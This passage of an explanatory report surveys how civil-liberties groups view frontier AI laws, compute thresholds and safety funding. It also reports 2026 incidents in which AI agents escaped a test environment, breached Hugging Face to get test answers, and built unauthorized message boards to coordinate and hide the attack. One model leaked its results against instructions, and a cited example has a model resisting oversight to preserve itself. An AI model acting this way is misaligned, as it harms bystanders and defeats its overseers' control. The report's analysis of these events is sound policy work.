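# What Civil-Liberties Groups Say About Frontier AI Regulation and AI Safety Funding

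## The groups, the proposals and the events behind the debate

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposals that place duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI safety funding is public or private money for research on keeping such models under human control. Many people who want both fear that a future AI system could cause mass death or permanently escape human control. Civil-liberties groups, whose main purpose is to defend privacy, free expression, due process or equal treatment, approach the same proposals with different concerns. A law that lets an official switch off a model, or requires a cloud company to keep a record of its customers, creates a new power. These groups exist largely to ask who will hold such powers and what will limit them, though their answers differ.

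### What the laws would regulate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Each law defines the term differently, and models drop out of the category as more capable ones appear.

Developers train such a model by passing a very large quantity of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and correcting those numbers repeatedly until the network's output is close to what they want. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For networks that use all their parameters on every piece of text, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9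 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This figure appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, although it measures how much computation went into training rather than what the finished model can do.

If the developer then publishes the parameters, the result is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, do what their developers or users intend. The worry behind it is that a system could act against those intentions even without malice. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the example of a model that calculates it must preserve itself to carry out its instructions, and so works to reduce oversight and prevent updates to itself.

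Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. Statutes more often use the term catastrophic risk, which covers mass casualties or very large damage. This is broader than extinction but much narrower than all the harm AI can do. Present harms are the injuries AI systems already cause, including surveillance, discrimination, wrongful decisions and the exploitation of workers. The documents do not always use the terms this way. *About Us*, from the Washington privacy group EPIC, calls mass surveillance an "existential threat" to privacy and democracy, a use of the phrase unrelated to extinction.

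### The proposals

The proposals fall into eight families:

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer acquires legal duties.
- A pause stops the development of more capable models for a time, a compute cap forbids training above a set amount or makes it subject to permission, and a ban would rule out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- Limits on open-weight models would restrict the publication of parameters or attach conditions to it.
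- Customer identification, often under the banking term know-your-customer, obliges cloud providers to record who rents large amounts of computing power, and some proposals would track the chips as well.
- A shutdown order is a government order to suspend, throttle or switch off a model.
- Disclosure, testing and audit duties oblige developers to publish their safety practices, report incidents or let outsiders check their work.
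- Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, so it decides whether a state may impose any of these duties at all.
- Research funding would put more money into alignment and related work.

### The civil-liberties groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), founded in 1990 and funded by donations, litigates, analyses policy, organises activists and writes software. It favours a form of use-based regulation, meaning rules that apply to the use of an AI system and not to the model itself. It wants lawmakers to focus on "who uses AI, what products they use, and how they use them". EFF would try existing tools first, such as privacy lawsuits and transparency measures. Where those fall short, it wants protections that fit the problem, such as a comprehensive privacy law to address concerns about AI and privacy. It also wants new developers to be able to compete with today's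 largest companies. Most of the proposals listed above apply to the model or the hardware, so EFF's approach raises a question about their form that comes before the question of where to set a threshold.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, is much older and much larger, with more than four million members and supporters and a network of state affiliates. It litigates, and it lobbies Congress and state legislatures. It defends the speech of groups such as the Ku Klux Klan because, it argues, a government that has the power to violate one person's rights can use that power against everyone. The ACLU also takes pride in having resisted measures that frightened citizens accepted in the name of national security, above all the internment of Japanese-Americans in 1942. Neither argument is about AI, but both are relevant to any proposal justified by an emergency.

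Since 1994, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has conducted research, filed lawsuits, requested government records and submitted amicus briefs, the written arguments that outsiders submit to a court. EPIC considers the use of AI in the United States poorly regulated and wants transparency, oversight and accountability for both commercial and government systems. The organisations therefore do not all oppose regulation.

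The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) works more closely with both legislators and industry. Its *Annual Report 2020* (2021) describes its mission as putting democracy and individual rights at the centre of the digital revolution. SAG-AFTRA's *Alexandra Reeve Givens*, a biography of CDT's chief executive on the actors' union's website, says that CDT advocates to policymakers and courts in the United States and Europe, and works with technology companies to improve their policies and product designs. The Brennan Center for Justice, at New York University's law school, has the widest remit of the American groups. Its *About Us* page describes it as a think tank, an advocacy group and a communications operation in one, and lists reforms concerning voting, campaign money, electoral districts and imprisonment.

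AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich, builds tools to examine automated decision-making and publicises misuse and discrimination. Its statement of principles, *Vision, Mission & Values*, also raises the question of whether a given use of an algorithm is justified in the first place.

EDRi (European Digital Rights) is a network of organisations. Its *Who we are* lists three concerns: the power of companies and governments over information, privacy and surveillance, and an open and just internet. *Our Network* lists more than 50 members, including the American groups EFF and EPIC, so American and European groups are less separate than they seem. AlgorithmWatch is not on the list.

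This report includes Access Now, although the group works globally. It has more than 130 staff on five continents, runs a 24-hour digital security helpline for activists and journalists, makes small grants, and leads an international campaign against government internet shutdowns.

Fight for the Future is a campaign group. Its *The Future is Ours* describes a deliberately small team of technologists, creatives and policy experts that turns obscure policy questions into mass online campaigns. The group's documents are likely to be shorter and blunter than a CDT comment to a regulator.

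### Allies and opponents with other purposes

Other organisations argue over the same bills for different reasons, and it is important not to count them as civil-liberties groups when they agree with one.

Public Citizen is a consumer group that, according to its *About Us*, has opposed corporate power since 1971 by lobbying, petitioning regulators and suing the government when it fails to act. The R Street Institute holds opposite views on economic policy. Its *About R Street* describes its mission as supporting free markets and limited, effective government, and also mentions individual liberty, innovation and consumer choice. Either group could object to an AI law in words that EFF might also use, but want something quite different in its place.

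Mozilla and Hugging Face advocate open technology. *We're building a better Internet* describes Mozilla's aim of keeping the internet a global public resource, open to all. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation owns a commercial company, and Mozilla lists a separate AI venture among its entities. Hugging Face is a company that Transformer describes as hosting AI tools and content. Restrictions on open-weight models would directly affect its business. EFF and EPIC do not share that interest, though it is no reason to dismiss Hugging Face's arguments.

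Other organisations in the debate exist to prevent catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, does advocacy, education and grantmaking. Its *Our mission* states the aim of steering technology "away from extreme large-scale risks". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, conducts safety research, trains researchers and advocates for safety standards, according to its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. These organisations differ from the civil-liberties groups, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The Future of Life Institute counts the concentration of power among the dangers it opposes. It also objects that companies are developing frontier AI in an "unsafe and unaccountable manner", and any of the privacy groups could make the same complaint about accountability.

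The groups also differ in whose money they accept, which matters because each side in the debate suspects the other of speaking for industry. The ACLU and R Street accept no government money, and Public Citizen accepts none from governments or corporations. Access Now is funded partly by companies and development agencies, and it publishes what it receives.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Until July 2026, much of this argument was about things that might happen. Then OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed two incidents within two days. In both, unreleased models had reached systems outside the company.

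OpenAI made the first disclosure on 20 July. An unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn the model from internal use. Micah Carroll, one of its safety researchers, said the company had since improved its safeguards and resumed using the model internally.

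The second incident was more serious because it had a victim. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* recounts that OpenAI had been running an internal cybersecurity evaluation with its normal restrictions reduced. The models got out of the test environment, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, they were trying to get answers for the test. Hugging Face said the agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and that it had found no sign of tampering with public models, public datasets or its software supply chain.

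The breach is good evidence that a leading developer could fail to contain its own models during a test, and that this could harm a bystander. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the reported damage was limited and the developer had itself loosened the restrictions. People who fear catastrophe will reply that future models will be more capable than the ones tested. The incident does not settle that disagreement, but it makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation.

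On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a powerful system to be limited or shut down after a serious incident. They cited the breach in support of the bill, but the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach.

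By September the pressure had several sources. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes a planned Senate inquiry into OpenAI's part in the attack. Senator Josh Hawley had written to the company with 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, apparently prompted mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, rather than by the breach. Coxon warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. OpenAI itself was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed one law on independent assessment of frontier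 models and another that sets up a register of AI auditors.

According to the same account, the civil-liberties group CDT and the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter from more than two dozen advocates on the left and the right. The advocates asked the Trump administration to publish the terms of a voluntary AI security framework. The White House had so far shared the details only with a handful of technology companies.

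### How to read a position

In that letter, the signatories demand that the government disclose how it will review frontier models before their wider release. A signatory may think the review framework too weak, too strong or unlawful and still want to read it, so signing commits an organisation to little beyond the request for disclosure.

Bills also change, so a group's praise for one draft can't be taken as support for the next, and its objections may no longer apply. An earlier version of California's SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers, would have made public the companies' reports on the risks of models they use internally. After fierce opposition from companies, Transformer reports, negotiators dropped that requirement, and developers now file the reports privately with a state office. Dates also matter because a statement from June 2026 predates the Hugging Face breach,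 and its author may have reconsidered since.

Statements also need to be attributed to the right speaker. The ACLU's state affiliates do their own work in the statehouses, so a letter from one of them should be attributed to that affiliate. EDRi gives its members an equal voice in its political positions and has strict rules about when they can speak on its behalf, so its statements should be attributed to the network, not to EFF or EPIC individually. Access Now's board, which includes the security expert Bruce Schneier, does not determine policy positions, and its members may hold views that differ from the organisation's. An employee's remarks on a panel or on social media should likewise not be assumed to represent the employer's position.

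A group's silence is hard to interpret. One with a few lawyers and many surveillance cases may have no published view on compute caps simply because nobody there has had time to write one.

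## Should preventing extinction come before present harms?

The dispute over priorities is older than most of the bills. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app, responded within days in an interview that Malay Mail carried. She thought such predictions overshadowed harms that researchers had already documented, such as racial bias in facial recognition. She also thought the industry had too much influence over the rules then being prepared, and wanted pressure for regulation to come from the people most at risk.

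The same article cites an EPIC report on AI harms, which lists the abuse of Kenyan workers who label data for AI models, the environmental damage from computing and the spread of AI-generated propaganda. Listing present harms does not commit EPIC to any view about extinction.

Others were blunter. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru spoke that June at RightsCon, Access Now's conference. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she regards talk of extinction as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

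Critics often made three arguments together, and each needs different evidence. The speculation argument is about what a government may act on:

1. A government should impose costly rules only against dangers whose likelihood it can justify to the people who bear the cost.
2. Nobody can justify any particular likelihood of extinction from AI.
3. Therefore a government should not impose costly rules to prevent extinction from AI.

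The crowding-out argument is about scarcity:

1. Legislators, funders and the public have limited time, money and concern to give to AI.
2. Attention to extinction takes some of what present harms would otherwise receive.
3. People who suffer present harms lose protection when that happens.
4. Therefore attention to extinction leaves those people worse protected.

The company-interest argument is about who gains:

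1. Talk of extinction makes AI products look powerful, makes their developers look responsible and points regulators towards systems that do not exist yet.
2. Developers gain investment and face lighter rules on their current products as a result.
3. Therefore talk of extinction serves AI companies.

A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. The company-interest argument could be entirely correct and the danger still real, just as lock manufacturers profit from the fear of burglary even though burglars exist.

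### AlgorithmWatch's objections

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out AlgorithmWatch's philosophical objections to effective altruism and longtermism at length in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Effective altruism advocates using evidence, and often calculation, to decide how to do good. Longtermism, as they define it, is the idea that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. They write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, and they accept that future people matter morally. They object to the two schools' method and to the outsized attention given to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities.

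Loi and colleagues first criticize technological determinism, the assumption that technology advances along a fixed path. They argue that once people treat AGI as inevitable, its arrival constrains every other policy, when it should be one outcome that a society may promote or avoid. Citizens then debate how to align a superintelligence with human values instead of which AI systems they want, who should build them, and under what limits. Loi and colleagues quote Altman's claim that OpenAI knows how to build AGI. They also point out that a long essay on the coming "intelligence explosion" by the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse leaves out the environmental damage from AI's energy use.

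This objection fits Altman better than many who fear extinction. One of the paper's examples of pessimistic determinism is a 2023 article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls in its title for AI development to be shut down, which implies that he thinks it can be stopped. The objection does apply to those who accept the race as given and ask only for more alignment research.

Loi and colleagues argue that numbers can conceal ignorance behind false precision. The probability of heads on a coin toss comes from repeated trials, while the probability of human-level AI by 2030 comes from expert opinion, yet both can be used in the same formula. They also suspect that longtermists are biased towards dangers with short causal chains. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave society unable to coordinate against an existential threat. They consider this path to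 collapse about as plausible as AI misalignment and say that longtermists give it far less attention. They do not measure this bias, and they acknowledge that establishing it would take empirical research.

Their last philosophical objection is that a policy against extinction isn't politically neutral, though it can seem so because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Deaths are easier to count than harms to dignity or justice, so a calculation gives those harms less weight. Many rights theorists also hold that a basic right limits what anyone may do to a person, however large the benefit to others. An expected-value calculation doesn't include such a limit unless someone adds it as a separate constraint.

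I read this as a criticism of one method, since concern for human rights can also lead to alarm about frontier AI. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, warned of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", a phrase broader than extinction, and called on states to govern frontier models under human rights law.

EFF also concentrates on present harms, for more practical reasons. Its February 2026 post, *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits*, supports the case for use-based regulation with the history of encryption, when officials thought only about criminals who hide evidence and proposed rules that would also have exposed dissidents. EFF says AI should never play a part in decisions to arrest or deport someone, place a child in foster care or refuse disability payments. It argues that a human reviewer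 does not solve the problem, because reviewers tend to defer to the machine or use it as cover for their own bias. EFF also cites an image-analysis tool that classed tumours as malignant when a ruler lay next to them.

 

EFF's general rule is that "the higher the stakes, the less this technology should be used". The post applies this rule to decisions about individual people and takes no position on extinction, but someone who fears a catastrophe could apply it to an AI system that runs a power grid. EFF also gave its views on AI's benefits and harms, and on responsible government intervention, to a House subcommittee hearing on frontier models and critical infrastructure on 4 June, some weeks before the Hugging Face breach came to light (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*).

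### The expected-value argument in numbers

AlgorithmWatch attacks a calculation that multiplies the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose human extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, a figure chosen here only for illustration, and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The expected loss is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion lives. That is more than the eight billion people now alive, so by this reasoning the one-in-a-million risk outweighs the certain loss of all their lives, and therefore any present injustice.

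Even without counting future generations, a 1% chance of losing today's eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8 billion). Loi and colleagues also use a 1% chance in their example, but they multiply it by virtually infinite future generations. Their criticism of that step does not apply to the 80 million figure.

| Objection | One in a million, 10¹⁶ future lives | 1%, eight billion living people |
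|---|---|---|
| The result depends on people who may never exist | Applies | Does not apply |
| A tiny chance of a vast loss could justify anything | Applies | Does not apply |
| The result swamps every present concern | Applies | Applies in part: 80 million is very large, but other harms can be compared with it |
| Nobody can justify the probability | Applies | Applies |
| Rights are not quantities to trade | Applies | Applies |
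| The sum does not show that a given law would help | Applies | Applies |

The last row matters for legislation because a law's benefit is the amount by which it reduces the risk, not the whole risk. If a law cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent eight million expected deaths among people now alive. If it cut the chance by only one in a million, it would prevent 8,000, and its harm to privacy or free expression could easily matter more. If 10¹⁶ future lives are also counted, the same reduction is worth ten billion lives, which would justify almost any law. If only living people count, supporters have to show that their law reduces the risk enough to outweigh its harms.

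### How much evidence a government needs

The remaining weak point is the 1% probability. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no such number should guide public policy. Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction from AI. They can also use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of AI progress and its governance, so forecasters have only personal judgment to rely on.

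Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put it at 3% and the median forecasting specialist at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, and a quarter at 0.25% or less. In a population of eight billion, the two medians correspond to 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths.

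Forecasters' past accuracy is a poor guide to whose estimates of rare disasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, they would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. Someone with an excellent record on elections could therefore exaggerate the risk of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone noticing.

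However, the unreliability of risk estimates doesn't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to suspect that the estimates are exaggerated, such as that people who believe in AI's power tend to become AI researchers. They also concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful.

The philosopher Huw Price builds his reply on that difficulty. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the rate was nearer one in 100. Nobody had a large statistical trial to settle the matter, but the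 managers still had to decide. Price concludes that rough expert judgment is unavoidable whenever doing nothing is also a choice. He answers the worry that a tiny chance of a vast disaster could forbid anything by arguing that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

Price illustrates his view of the burden of proof with the criminal courts, where the prosecution carries it because a wrongful conviction is so harmful. A civil-liberties lawyer could use the same example to argue that the state should carry the burden when it wants to stop someone from publishing a model or to inspect a company's customer records, because a mistaken restriction is harmful too. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about open models, saying that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

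The speculation argument is therefore weak against proposals for research or incident reports, which place little burden on the public if the danger proves imaginary, but much stronger against a ban on publication. Price's principle gives a government reason to investigate a danger but does not determine which law it should pass.

### Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the crowding-out argument. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and the second had equal numbers from the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks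 or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. But after adjustment for multiple tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051), and there was no such drop in the larger third study.

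The study is good evidence that one frightening story doesn't make people forget discrimination or misinformation, but poor evidence about the effects of years of coverage, because participants answered after a single reading. Participants could also rate both dangers highly without choosing between them. Committee chairs and foundations do have to choose, because hearing time and grant money are limited. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

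Swoboda and colleagues use examples to support their case about legislators. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that EFF also wrote a letter about, and signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

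The examples show that a government can deal with both kinds of harm, but not how many privacy or discrimination laws would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, researchers would have to compare hearings, staff time and votes before and after 2023, preferably across several legislatures. Work on extinction could plausibly displace work on present harms. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, sent members home to campaign although more than 100 Democrats had asked him to cancel the recess and work on AI safeguards. Common Dreams judged that Congress was unlikely to legislate before January 2027. With so little floor time, a frontier bill could displace a privacy bill, though a single bill could also carry both.

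People who fear extinction usually reply that the two concerns help each other. Price asks why a society should not care about both, since decisions about AI now will limit later ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this case for AI worries in general, but acknowledges that some people do use one worry to dismiss another. Swoboda and colleagues admit that real trade-offs also exist. For example, removing biased material from training data might do little about loss of control.

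In response, Loi and colleagues agree that accountability work and long-term safety research could inform each other, but think cooperation breaks down when one side's method gives extinction overwhelming weight in advance. That criticism fits a calculation that counts 10¹⁶ future lives, but not someone who worries about people alive today and is willing to compare their deaths with other harms.

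### Whom the talk serves

Loi and colleagues also make the company-interest argument. They say longtermist concern about superintelligence costs a company nothing in the near term, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, the company can point to its safety research and avoid questions about the harm its products do now. They add that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, paid for a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access but not that the fellow changed anything Heinrich did, and Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, not an AI developer.

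AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* cites changes in official language as evidence. American documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning. Policymakers' vocabulary clearly changed, but the benefit to companies is harder to see in this example, because the European Union was then working on the AI Act, whose draft classed certain AI systems as high-risk and required companies to share data and risk assessments with regulators.

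Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would choose this strategy. Tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and a company that warns of extinction invites regulation. They mention OpenAI employees who complained to the American financial regulator in 2024 that the company's agreements restricted them from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to spread fear of its own technology would have little reason to restrict such reports.

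Events in 2026 make the argument harder to apply to everyone who issues such warnings. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that employees of leading developers, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach. A pause, unlike a statement, costs a company money. A sceptic can still answer that today's leaders would gain from a slowdown that also stopped their rivals, and that the companies would help write its terms. Whittaker's 2023 warning about industry influence over regulation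 covers that possibility.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

By September, about 1,200 agents were known to have been involved in the Hugging Face breach, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The agents had built message boards without permission and used them to coordinate the attack and attempts to cover it up. By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

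Cotra's 50% figure describes how close the event felt to a takeover, not the probability of one. Suppose a catastrophe requires that agents escape control, that they can do irreparable damage, and that people fail to stop them in time. Someone who had put those chances at 50%, 10% and 20% would have estimated the total risk at 1%. Now that agents have escaped, the first chance rises to nearly 100% and the total to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an incident can double an estimate that still depends mostly on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about past cases still applies to extinction, but it is now weaker for escapes from tests, which have happened several times.

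Some commentators interpret the breach less dramatically. In *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, Fernández-Macías (2026) argues that the agents were being obedient, since they broke out to complete tasks people had given them and had no goals of their own. He places responsibility on whoever sets the agents' goals and operating conditions. This supports AlgorithmWatch's demand for accountability but does little to reassure those who fear loss of control, whose usual example is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) adds that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that many observers accepted the industry's account too quickly. If he is right, the breach is better evidence of OpenAI's carelessness than of the agents' power.

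Legislators no longer need to forecast extinction to justify a frontier AI law. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (3 September 2026), Gounardes, Bores and three other state legislators from New York, Illinois and California cited reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The objection that extinction risk is speculative does not apply to a law against such conduct, which has already occurred, though it still applies to a law whose burdens are justified only if extinction is likely.

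Whittaker still held this view in October. In El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026), she calls the risk very real but dismisses warnings that AI will turn on humanity as "ghost stories" without a scientific basis, and says careless use is the more immediate danger. Swoboda and colleagues would answer that finding out which kinds of carelessness matter most may require studying extreme scenarios. Whittaker gives an extreme example herself, citing a CNN report that a chatbot used by American intelligence invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and that the United States allegedly prepared a military response. In *Signal'ın direktörü Meredith Whittaker*, a Turkish version of the same interview, she says that a system that nearly caused a war with China does not deserve to be called superintelligent.

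## Which models and which harms a frontier law covers

Legislators writing a frontier AI law have to decide which models it covers and which harms it should prevent. California's legislature has passed two such bills. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed the second, SB 53, the following year, according to *California's approach to AI governance*, a review by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The European Union made its own choices in the AI Act. Civil-liberties groups disagree about which models and harms a law should cover, and about whether its scope should be defined by model at all.

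### Parameters, dollars and operations

Model size is the number of parameters in the finished network. Training cost is what the developer spends to produce it, usually counted as the price of the computing power. Both can change independently of training compute, which is what a compute threshold is based on. Training a small model on much more text takes more compute and money but doesn't change the model's size. When chips become cheaper, the same training run costs less, with no change in compute or model size.

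As a formula, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, process the token. The other four or so calculate how each parameter should change. For a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ in both California bills, so a developer could have legal duties in the EU for a model that California's law doesn't cover.

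| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15.6 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Just above | Below |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 405 billion | 42 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Above | Just above |
| 70 billion | 240 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Above | Just above |

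The models in the last two rows have the same status under a compute threshold, though one is almost six times the size of the other. Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion of them at a time would need about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is under both thresholds. A size threshold might still cover that model.

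SB 1047 used both compute and cost to decide which models it covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June, defines a covered model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The two figures imply a price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations. If prices halved, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $50 million, and only runs above 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be covered.

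In R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a free-market coalition objected that the bill's dollar threshold was unfair to whoever trained first, because a competitor could train a model six months later, when computing was cheaper, and face no regulation. The coalition also expected companies and the regulator to argue over what a training run costs, and the regulator to inspect the accounts of companies below the threshold to make sure they were below it. The Assembly committee thought the dollar threshold left a gap in protection. The new regulator could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar figure, so the legislature would have had to act again if models trained with 10²⁶ operations for less than that amount turned out to be dangerous.

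A compute threshold suits fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, even less well. Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned model became a new model with a new responsible developer only if the tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The committee doubted that figure. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications. If both numbers are right, fine-tuning on one token for every 65 million in the original training can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

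The committee did not claim that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth as much compute, and the committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause the harms covered by the bill. Better data and designs might one day make a 10²⁵ model dangerous. It is also possible that 10²⁶ models will prove harmless and the paperwork for them will overwhelm the regulator.

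A threshold written into a statute therefore goes out of date, and legislatures differ on who may change it. SB 1047 gave that power to a new state division. Under SB 53, according to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature, once a year from 2027. European regulators have more freedom. Besides the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, they may consider a model's parameters, data, cost, energy use, test results and reach, such as 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a model below the threshold. That flexibility keeps the law current but weakens the threshold's main advantage, that a developer can work out in advance whether the law applies.

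SB 53 kept the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, dropped the threshold for training cost and added one for the developer's revenue. The heavier duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations objected that small developers can also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had warned against thresholds based on company size for the same reason. Small developers above the compute threshold do escape SB 53's heavier duties, though they must still make some basic disclosures. The group also feared that size thresholds would cover large companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. That problem hardly arises under SB 53, because revenue matters only for a company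 that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

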